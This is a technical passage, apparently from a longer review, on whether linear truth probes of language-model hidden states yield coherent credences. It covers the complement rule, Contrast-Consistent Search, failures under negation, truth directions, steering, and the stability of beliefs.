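For a linear probe with a logistic output, the answer depends on where the two hidden states lie. Let s₊ be the score for p and s₋ the score for not-p. The logistic function has the property that 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s). The credences therefore sum to 1 exactly when

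σ(s₊) = 1 − σ(s₋) = σ(−s₋)

Since σ never gives the same value for two different scores, this holds only if s₊ = −s₋, or in other words if the two scores sum to 0. Writing the scores out and dividing by 2 gives

w·(h₊ + h₋)/2 + b = 0

The left side is the score the probe would give to the point halfway between the two hidden states. So the credences sum to 1 exactly when this midpoint lies on the decision boundary. Credences of 0.9 and 0.3 correspond to scores of about 2.20 and −0.85, so the midpoint has a score of about 0.67. This puts it on the "true" side of the boundary, with a credence of 0.66.

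Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the complement rule is a stronger condition than correct classification. To classify a pair correctly, the probe only has to put the true sentence on one side of the boundary and the false one on the other, but to satisfy the rule it must also put them equally far from the boundary. For example, scores of 4 and −0.5 lie on opposite sides, but they give credences of 0.98 and 0.38, which sum to 1.36 instead of 1.

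The credences for a sentence and its negation can also sum to almost 1 just because the hidden states barely vary along the probe's direction. Every score may then be close to 0 and every credence close to 0.5. For example, scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give credences that sum to 1.0075, even though both scores are on the same side of the boundary. Scores of 3 and −2.5 give credences that sum to 1.03, which is further from 1, but this probe clearly distinguishes the two sentences. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose judging the sum of the scores relative to the size of the individual scores.

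The average of the sums s₊ + s₋ can also mislead. Many researchers subtract the mean of all the hidden states before training and leave out the constant b. If the data consist of complete pairs, the scores then average 0, and so do the sums. One pair with a sum of 2 and another with a sum of −2 would cancel out, so the researcher needs to look at the absolute value of each pair's sum.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

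Researchers can use the complement rule to find a probe, instead of training the probe on labels and then checking it against the rule. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that works this way, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS needs no truth labels, which is useful where people don't know the answers or get them wrong. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features in a model other than truth would be consistent under negation.

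The method begins with contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts where exactly one is correct. For the question "Are cats mammals?", one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". A statement and its negation also form a contrast pair. The researcher runs both texts through the model and saves their hidden states.

The two texts in each pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. They also adjust the scale. This process, called normalisation, gives the two groups the same mean, so they no longer form separate clusters. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference may not be truth.

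A probe then assigns a credence p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text. Training searches for the probe with the lowest average loss, where the loss for each pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, penalizes pairs that don't sum to 1. On its own it has a trivial solution, which is to give every text 0.5. Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss, the second term, to prevent this. It is small when at least one of the two credences is close to 0. It would not work alone either, because a probe could give every text a credence of 0. Some examples show how the terms interact:

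| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For a statement and its negation, the incoherent probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 have a lower CCS loss than the coherent probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Levinstein and Herrmann object that the confidence loss pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. They conclude that CCS could at best reveal a model's full beliefs, not its credences.

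After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the credence that the answer is "Yes", and they may still differ. CCS averages them:

½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.3 gives 0.8. An average above 0.5 means "Yes", but this assumes that high numbers mean "true". A probe whose high numbers mean "false" could have just as low a loss. Burns and colleagues suggest settling this with a conjunction. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false, so their conjunction should be false. The group that contains the conjunction is the false one. In their experiments, they instead used whichever labelling was more accurate, so a probe could never score below 50%.

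Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already been trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Hidden states can therefore contain usable information that the model's answers don't reveal.

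Negation consistency may not explain CCS's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem repeated CCS on Llama 2 7B with each term of its loss removed in turn. Across five datasets, probes trained only on the confidence loss averaged between 81 and 100% accuracy, compared with 60 to 70% for probes trained only on the consistency loss. Blocking the trivial solution in other ways didn't make up for the missing confidence loss. They explain that the confidence loss favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, and that truth is often one of those directions in contrast pairs.

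### Why training on the rule spoils the test

If researchers choose a probe because its outputs obey the complement rule, they can't use those outputs as evidence that the model obeys it. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At the model's last layer, one probe's output averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for negated sentences. These averages sum to almost exactly 1, but the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

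Normalisation is meant to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from giving one group consistently higher scores on its training data, because it gives both groups the same mean. But the results Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from a small nonlinear network, which can use other differences between the groups. Linear probes also have problems, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

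Testing the probe on new pairs helps only a little, because it can show only that some feature of the hidden states reverses when the researcher adds "not", and the presence of "not" is itself such a feature. Averaging the two outputs makes the test uninformative, because the averaged scores for a statement and its negation, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] and ½[p⁻ + (1 − p⁺)], sum to 1 whatever the probe outputs.

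A probe trained on truth labels has a milder version of the same problem. The correct labels for p and not-p already sum to 1, so a probe that gives 0.98 to every true statement and 0.02 to every false one satisfies the complement rule just by being accurate. The rule is a more independent test on claims the probe is uncertain about. Researchers can also check a rule that played no part in training, for example by training a probe on simple statements and their negations, then applying the partition check to "p and q" and "p and not-q".

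### Adding "Yes" and "No" to both statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed a variant of CCS to study polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something) more closely. They pair a harmful statement about a group of people with a safe one, often its negation, and write each statement once with "Yes" added and once with "No", which gives four texts. They train a probe with the usual CCS loss and compare its outputs on the four texts.

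The method works the same way for ordinary facts. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the outputs for "Paris is in France" followed by "Yes" and "No", and let n⁺ and n⁻ be the outputs for "Paris is not in France" followed by "Yes" and "No". Accepting the statement should go with rejecting its negation, so a⁺ should be close to n⁻, and a⁻ close to n⁺. The first of the two measures, Polar Consistency, has the size

½[(a⁺ − n⁻)² + (a⁻ − n⁺)²]

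It is positive if both endings favour the same statement and negative if they favour different ones. Values near 0 are best. The other measure is the Contradiction Index:

a⁺n⁺ + a⁻n⁻

Sadiekh and colleagues describe it as the probability that the model agrees with both statements or disagrees with both. This calculation treats the two responses as independent. Lower values are supposed to be better. The first and last rows below use numbers from their paper:

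| Case | a⁺ | a⁻ | n⁺ | n⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and nearly coherent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain and coherent | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Incoherent | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Agrees with both statements | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The Contradiction Index is worse for the uncertain but coherent case than for the incoherent one, so it partly measures uncertainty. Polar Consistency is closer to a test of the complement rule. When the "Yes" and "No" outputs for each statement sum to 1, its magnitude is (a⁺ + n⁺ − 1)², which is 0.2² = 0.04 in the incoherent case. But it is also 0 if every output is 0.5, and positive and negative values can cancel out in an average.

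Some of the pairs Sadiekh and colleagues used are not strict negations. "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields" express opposing attitudes, but credences in them don't have to sum to 1. A probe trained on such pairs might detect whether a statement is harmful rather than whether the model represents it as true.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

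Researchers also need to know how incoherent a set of credences is. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Schervish and colleagues and by Staffel that makes degrees of coherence precise. A simple measure is the distance between the credences and the nearest coherent set.

For readings of 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p, the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2, so both have to move by 0.1. The root-mean-square correction is

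√[(0.1² + 0.1²) / 2] = 0.1

For any pair, this is half the absolute difference between the sum and 1, as long as the nearest coherent numbers lie between 0 and 1. They always do when both readings are between 0 and 1.

The same idea works for a whole algebra. Suppose a probe gives readings x₁ to xₙ for n propositions. The distance from coherence is the smallest value of

√[((x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²) / n]

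where c₁ to cₙ are credences that obey the probability axioms. For propositions built from p and q, a computer can search for the four cell credences that bring the whole assignment closest to the readings. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the set of coherent assignments.

Suppose a probe returns 0.8 for p, 0.7 for q and 0.4 for "p and q". The conjunction is below its lower bound of 0.5. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433. Each reading moves by about 0.033, which is the distance. The projection spreads the correction over all three readings and doesn't show which was mistaken.

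Checking more propositions can reveal errors that the negation test misses. If a probe returns 0.5 for everything, its distance from coherence is 0 for any statement and its negation, but 0.25 across all sixteen propositions built from p and q. The nearest coherent assignment gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations of truth values for p and q, so propositions true in one combination should get 0.25 and those true in three should get 0.75. The contradiction should get 0 and the tautology 1.

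The distance depends on which propositions the researcher includes, since many easy ones can hide a few serious errors. It also quickly gets harder to compute as sentences are added, because twenty independent sentences already produce more than a million cells. Random errors in the readings increase the distance on average even if the underlying credences are coherent, so researchers need to know how noisy their readings are.

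### Controls

A probe can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles negation. Researchers can check for these by changing one thing at a time:

- A paraphrase that preserves the meaning should leave the credence roughly the same. If rewording a sentence typically shifts the credence by 0.1, a pair that sums to 1.05 is not good evidence of a problem with negation.
- Double negation should restore the original credence. A probe that lowered its output for every "not" would give "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" an even lower credence than "Paris is not in France".
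- When there are exactly two possibilities, researchers can compare "not" with an explicit alternative. For a whole number, "not even" and "odd" are equivalent. If the credences in "even" and "odd" sum to 1 but those in "even" and "not even" don't, the word "not" is probably causing the trouble.
- Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker shows whether the probe is reacting merely to an extra word. Sadiekh and colleagues used "ttt", so that "are not" became "are ttt".
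- Repeating the measurement shows how much the result depends on chance. The same model normally computes the same hidden state for the same text, so the researcher has to retrain the probe from different random starting points or on different samples of statements.
- Statements with unknown answers, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even", test coherence where a probe cannot succeed just by learning which statements are true.

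In the bigger models that Sadiekh and colleagues tested, replacing "not" with a meaningless marker changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. These scores differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between a dataset of strict negations and one that also included reworded pairs. The probes were therefore reacting to "not" specifically, rather than to any extra word. A probe that detected "not" without regard to truth would show the same effect, so researchers have to consider accuracy too. In this dataset, "not" appeared in about half of both the harmful and the safe statements, so a probe that only detected the word couldn't have told them apart.

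Repeating the training matters most on datasets where probes don't all find the same direction. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points. On statements about cities, accuracy was about 99% every time. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A researcher who trained only one probe on that dataset could have concluded that it had found either a good truth direction or almost none. Their own method calculates the direction directly, so it doesn't need random starting points.

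For statements with unknown answers, a credence of 0.5 is often reasonable, but a probe that has learned nothing may return 0.5 too. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest giving the model a situation with known chances. For example, a ball is drawn at random from an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones. The credence that it is purple should be 0.4, and the credences that it is yellow and that it is not purple should both be 0.6. A probe that always returned 0.5 would get all three wrong.

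## What happens when probes meet negated and compound sentences?

Researchers have mostly tested whether a probe still separates true sentences from false ones when the sentences contain "not". Early probes failed this test, while later ones do well. A harder test is whether a probe's credences are coherent, for example whether its credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1. Tests of coherence are newer, and the most detailed one so far concerns conditional sentences rather than negation.

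### Probes trained on affirmative sentences

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on hidden states from OPT 6.7B, a model from Facebook with 6.7 billion weights. The probes did well on topics they hadn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, which has about 33 billion weights. For each topic and layer they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate. They then tested probes on negated statements, about half of which were true:

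| Test statements | What the probes trained on | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative statements on other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative statements on other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative statements on all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Affirmative statements on other topics | 72–77% |
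| Negated statements about companies | Affirmative statements on other topics | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | Affirmative statements on all topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

The probes' accuracy of 37 to 41% on negated statements is worse than guessing, so they were probably responding in part to something that "not" doesn't reverse. A probe that ignored "not" would judge "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as if it were "The earth orbits the sun". Since the probes were right about 82% of the time on the original statements, ignoring "not" would make them right only about 18% of the time on the negations. A probe that called every sentence with "not" false would be right about half the time. The actual accuracy lies between these two figures.

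Adding some negated sentences to the training data helped surprisingly little. The probes that scored 53 to 60% had trained on the affirmative version of every statement in the test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere, such as being true and containing no negation. They expected more negated sentences to produce better probes, but doubted that any labelled dataset could rule out every such feature.

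### One truth direction or two?

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined how LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent short, clear statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". It plotted the hidden states of true and false statements along the directions in which they vary most. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements about cities separated from false ones, and true negated statements separated from false negated ones, but often along a different direction. The two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later layers.

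Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and a simpler feature, which is how closely the things named in a sentence are associated. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The model's text predictions show the same reversal. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave its text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

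A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can't rely on association, because association goes with truth in half the data and with falsehood in the other half. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, accuracy improved mainly on negated statements about Spanish words, so what the probes learned about "not" carried over to a new topic.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into an equation. They approximate the hidden state h of a statement as

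h ≈ μ + τt_G + τat_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average hidden state for statements on that topic, computed separately for affirmative and negated statements. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative. When they are negated, it points the other way.

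Going from false to true therefore moves the hidden state along t_G + t_P if the statement is affirmative, and along t_G − t_P if it is negated. A probe that trains only on affirmative statements will tend to find t_G + t_P. Whether it also works on negated statements depends on the dot product of the two directions:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is the longer vector, the probe also tends to score true negated statements higher than false ones. If they are equally long, the two directions are at right angles and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe tends to score the false ones higher, which could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance. This also fits the change across layers that Marks and Tegmark saw, if t_G becomes longer relative to t_P as the model processes a sentence.

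Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B at its twelfth layer, using statements on five of six topics, and tested them on the sixth. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of about 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements but near 0 for negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. They found the same two-dimensional arrangement in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families. A classifier using both directions distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

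### Why good classification is not enough

As Schouten and Bloem pointed out, correct classification doesn't guarantee that a probe's credences obey the complement rule. Bürger and colleagues' equation shows one way they can fail to. Suppose p is an affirmative statement, and the probe's decision boundary passes halfway between the average affirmative and the average negated hidden state. If w is the probe's list of weights, its scores for the two sentences are

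- w·t_G + w·t_P for p and −w·t_G + w·t_P for not-p, if p is true;
- −w·t_G − w·t_P for p and w·t_G − w·t_P for not-p, if p is false.

These leave out the difference between the two averages, which affects only how far apart the scores are. The general direction cancels out when we add the two scores, but the polarity-sensitive direction doesn't. The scores sum to 2w·t_P if p is true and to −2w·t_P if p is false, and the complement rule requires a sum of 0. For example, let w·t_G be 2 and w·t_P be 0.5:

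| | Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| p is false | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

(The sums come from unrounded credences.) The probe classifies all four sentences correctly, and the two sums average 1, but neither pair is coherent. The probe satisfies the rule only if it ignores the polarity-sensitive direction (w·t_P = 0). A researcher who chose the probe because it satisfies the rule couldn't then use it to test the model against that rule.

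The equation is also an approximation, and individual hidden states deviate from it. An AUROC of 0.98 doesn't measure how much the sums vary from one pair to another.

### Negating the question

A researcher can also leave the statement alone and negate the question. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and then asked each model either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?". Their main results on these questions come from four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from the first question and applied it to both. They also ran a similar comparison for two other judgements, whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe:

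| Judgement | Original probe, negated question | Adjusted probe, negated question | Probe trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Whether a response is safe | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

With the ordinary question about correctness, the original probe reached an AUROC of 0.815. To make the adjusted probe, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same input under different instructions. The differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight, which they removed from the probe. They did this without truth labels or the negated question they were going to test.

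The model's hidden states therefore still contained its assessment of the answer, and the original probe was misclassifying it. The probe did worst when the model's own answers accounted for the negation. To say that a correct answer is not incorrect, the model has to produce the word "No", and the probe had learned to associate hidden states that lead to "No" with wrong answers. A probe can fail a negation test because the model handles negation properly. Jang and colleagues found that this interference arises mainly in later layers, and that probes can already read the assessment in the middle ones.

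### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions also separate, but in later layers than simple statements. This makes sense if the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole. Bürger and colleagues report that their two directions are still enough for sentences with "and" and "or", and that the general truth direction works on these sentences even though it wasn't trained on them.

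*Probing the Geometry of Truth* similarly finds that probes trained only on simple statements generalised well to logical combinations. It also finds that not every model has a consistent truth direction. More capable models represent truth more strongly, and the difference is particularly clear for negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's results may therefore reflect the older model they used as well as their training data, which contained very few negated sentences.

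These results again measure how well probes tell true sentences from false ones, not whether the probabilities they assign are coherent. If a probe gives 0.7 to "Paris is in France", 0.9 to "Proust was French" and 0.8 to their conjunction, it classifies all three correctly but is incoherent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

Word order provides some direct evidence of incoherence. Dies and colleagues trained probes to estimate the probability of each combination of truth values for two statements joined by "and", and the estimates changed when they swapped the statements. To deal with this, they used one order throughout, which makes their results comparable with each other. But the effect of order means that the probe measures an attitude to a sentence at least as much as to a proposition.

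### Steering along a truth direction

Even a coherent readout wouldn't show a belief if the model didn't use what the readout measured. Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that affect the model's answer. They gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing a hidden state on the statement's last word or full stop shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

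They then steered these hidden states. To make a false statement look true to the model, they added a vector along a truth direction, and to make a true statement look false, they subtracted it. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words. In the results, 0 means that the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means that it treated false statements exactly as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse:

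| How they found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Difference between averages, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic probe, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference between averages, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

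The first method takes the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. It was about as accurate as the logistic probe at classifying statements, but steering with it usually had a much greater effect. So two probes can be similarly accurate even though one's direction affects the model's answers more. Including negated statements also made steering more effective in both models.

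The last row casts doubt on these results as proof that the model uses a representation of truth. That direction came from text that wasn't factual and differed only in how probable its final token was, yet it still changed many answers. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. For the negations, the correlation is −0.89. Steering negated statements would therefore be a better test, because a truth direction and a probability direction would have opposite effects.

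Jang and colleagues also steered models along their probe's direction. This made the models more inclined to call an answer correct, whether the required response was "Yes", "A" or "B", though the effect was about five times as strong for "Yes" as for "B". Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Because the same direction favoured different words under different instructions, it seems to affect the models' assessment of the answer and not just the probability of a particular word.

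### When other sentences come first

A believer should change her mind about a claim in response to relevant information, but not irrelevant information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo. They put a premise before each hypothesis and labelled the premise either correct or incorrect. For example, the premise that December is in New York's winter might come before the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December.

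Relevant premises changed probe scores in sensible ways. One logistic probe on the smaller Llama 2 gave hypotheses that followed from the premise an average score of 0.78 when the text called the premise correct and 0.59 when it called the premise incorrect. For hypotheses that contradicted the premise, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41, respectively. The probe had trained on hypotheses without premises, so it had not learned these effects from examples with premises.

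Irrelevant text had large effects too. For the same probe, replacing the premise with random letters changed the credence about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had about 90% of the real one's effect. Training the probes with premises present reduced these effects to roughly 40 to 70% of the real premise's. Schouten and colleagues concluded that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to models. The probes could be at fault, but the researchers found the problem with several training methods, so it's less likely that any one method is responsible.

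A model given a sentence such as "The statement 'December is during the winter for New York' is incorrect" could accept it for the sake of argument, as a reader accepts the premise of a story, or rely on what it learned in training about when winter is. It isn't obvious which it should do. The label should change the model's credence in the hypothesis in the first case but not in the second. Schouten and colleagues found that most probes fell between these two patterns. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo responded more to the labels than the version with only pre-training. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore make its hidden states reflect what the user has asserted.

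These experiments involve a lot of negation, but they don't test the complement rule. Schouten and colleagues combined the probe's outputs for the affirmed and negated versions of each hypothesis using the averaging formula from Contrast-Consistent Search. That formula makes the rule hold automatically.

In the larger Llama 2, Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden states at the end of an affirmed premise towards falsehood. Credences in hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by at most about ten percentage points, and credences in hypotheses that contradicted it rose. This modest effect shows that a premise's position along the truth direction influences the positions of later sentences, as one would expect if the model used the direction for inference.

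### Three-valued probes

Two studies from 2026 measure coherence itself. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to probes on whole hidden states and on single attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. They report that large models represent truth accurately, that steering reliably changes what the models do, and that probes trained on varied data find directions that work across subjects, but that coherence is only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and they conclude that models can have beliefs on some undemanding functionalist accounts.

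Dies and colleagues, who swapped the order of conjunctions, report exact distances from coherence. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and others contained invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They trained a probe to sort the statements into true, false and neither, using the hidden states of all the tokens in each statement rather than a single hidden state.

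Dies and colleagues treat "neither" as suspended judgement, which is doubtful. The probe learned "neither" from statements about things that don't exist, so it may be detecting unfamiliar names. On Friedman's view, never having heard of Norminsk is not enough to count as suspending judgement about it.

In an earlier study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled some of the others as true, retrained the probes and counted how many of the probes' classifications changed. Relabelling unfamiliar statements, which contained invented names, changed up to 40% of the classifications, with the largest effect for statements about word meanings. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the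 Pacific Ocean", changed at most 8.2%. The models' hidden states were the same throughout, so the beliefs that researchers infer from a probe can depend heavily on how they classify statements that the model has no information about.

### Conditional sentences and the distance from coherence

In the 2026 study, Dies and colleagues examined how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also found it somewhat plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo would be more fragile. They define the graded stability of a believed statement P as the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which P would still count as believed given x. To count as believed, P must stay above a threshold, which is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe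 gave to any statement the model believes. If P stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 statements x, its stability is 0.88.

To measure the effect of x on P, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained another three-valued probe on them. They labelled the training sentences with a rule from the logic of conditionals. If x is true or neither, the conditional has the same truth value as P. If x is false, the conditional is neither. This rule restricts which probabilities can go together:

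- The conditional is true only if P is true, so its probability of "true" can't exceed P's.
- It is false only if P is false, so its probability of "false" can't exceed P's.
- It is neither whenever x is false, so its probability of "neither" must be at least x's probability of "false".
- It is neither only if x is false or P is neither, so its probability of "neither" can't exceed the sum of those two probabilities.

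Suppose the probe gives P probabilities of 0.80 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.10 for neither, and gives x a 0.20 probability of being false. Then 0.72 for true, 0.06 for false and 0.22 for neither would be coherent probabilities for "Given x, P". Probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 would not be, because 0.85 is above P's 0.80 probability of being true and 0.10 is below x's 0.20 probability of being false.

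Because of the restriction on "true", this isn't ordinary conditional probability. Seeing lights on in the pharmacy should raise Ana's credence that it is open, but the probability that the conditional is true can't be higher than the probability of P alone. Dies and colleagues chose this measure so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count as a loss of support. They also calculated a more standard conditional probability from their probes on "x and P". The two methods gave very different absolute figures for stability, but their rankings of beliefs were positively correlated in every case.

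Exact coherence was very rare. No more than 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four conditions for any model and subject. But the distances from coherence were modest. For the nine probabilities of P, x and the conditional, the median root-mean-square distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Moving about 13 percentage points from "true" to "false" in one of the three sets of probabilities, while leaving the other two alone, gives a distance of 0.062. The equivalent for cities is about 3 points.

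These distances are small, perhaps partly because the probes accurately reproduce training labels that already satisfy all four conditions. The distance is smallest for cities, the subject where truth is most clear-cut. Herrmann and Levinstein had expected many structures inside a model to be approximately coherent anyway. The result also depends on the probe, since one that used the difference between averages, like Marks and Tegmark's, was further from coherence.

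This also doesn't test negation directly. About half the statements in the data are negated, such as "Vancomycin is not indicated for the treatment of lower respiratory tract infections", but the four conditions only relate P and x to "Given x, P". None of them tests whether the probabilities of "true" and "false" swap between P and not-P, so a model could satisfy all four and still give high probabilities of "true" to both a statement and its negation.

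### Do less stable beliefs give way more easily?

Graded stability differed between subjects. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The probe's confidence in a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. Much of the rest was systematic, as the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. Dies and colleagues caution that this agreement between models could come from the statements or the probing method, which were the same for every model.

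They then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. For each model and subject, they paired believed statements that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. After each challenge, they recorded how much the probability of the original answer had changed.

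On average, the less stable statements moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The consistent direction suggests a real connection between the hidden states and behaviour, although the combinations share models and statements and so are not independent. The measure also counts increases in confidence as movement, so a model whose confidence in its answer rose under pressure would look as unstable as one whose confidence fell.

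### Models that outsiders can't probe

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can probe only models whose weights they can download. The largest model in the 2026 study by Dies and colleagues has 72 billion weights, and the newest came out in March 2025. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same tests on their own closed models.

It is hard to predict what probes would find in the strongest closed models. Marks and Tegmark saw truth directions line up better in larger models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found stronger truth directions in more capable models, especially under negation. If that trend continues, the strongest closed models should do better than any model in these studies. Other measures don't show this trend. Schouten and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2 was not consistently less affected by irrelevant premises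 than the smaller one, and Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the stability of its beliefs. Outsiders can test only a closed model's answers and whatever token probabilities the developer makes available.

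## How coherent are the probabilities in models' answers?

A researcher who has only a model's answers can still ask it related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson ran a similar check in 2023 on the token probabilities of a model that was not a chatbot. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments broke the axioms of probability in ways that resembled human errors, though their study covered only simple cases with two events. Newer studies test more capable models on many more logical relations.

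### Two readouts, two verdicts

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked two systems their linked questions. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model that anyone can download. In 100 of the 160 cases, the systems judged how one sentence relates to another. In the other 60, they judged what some medical research implies about a question. Each case had three possible labels, which made 480 pairs of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?".

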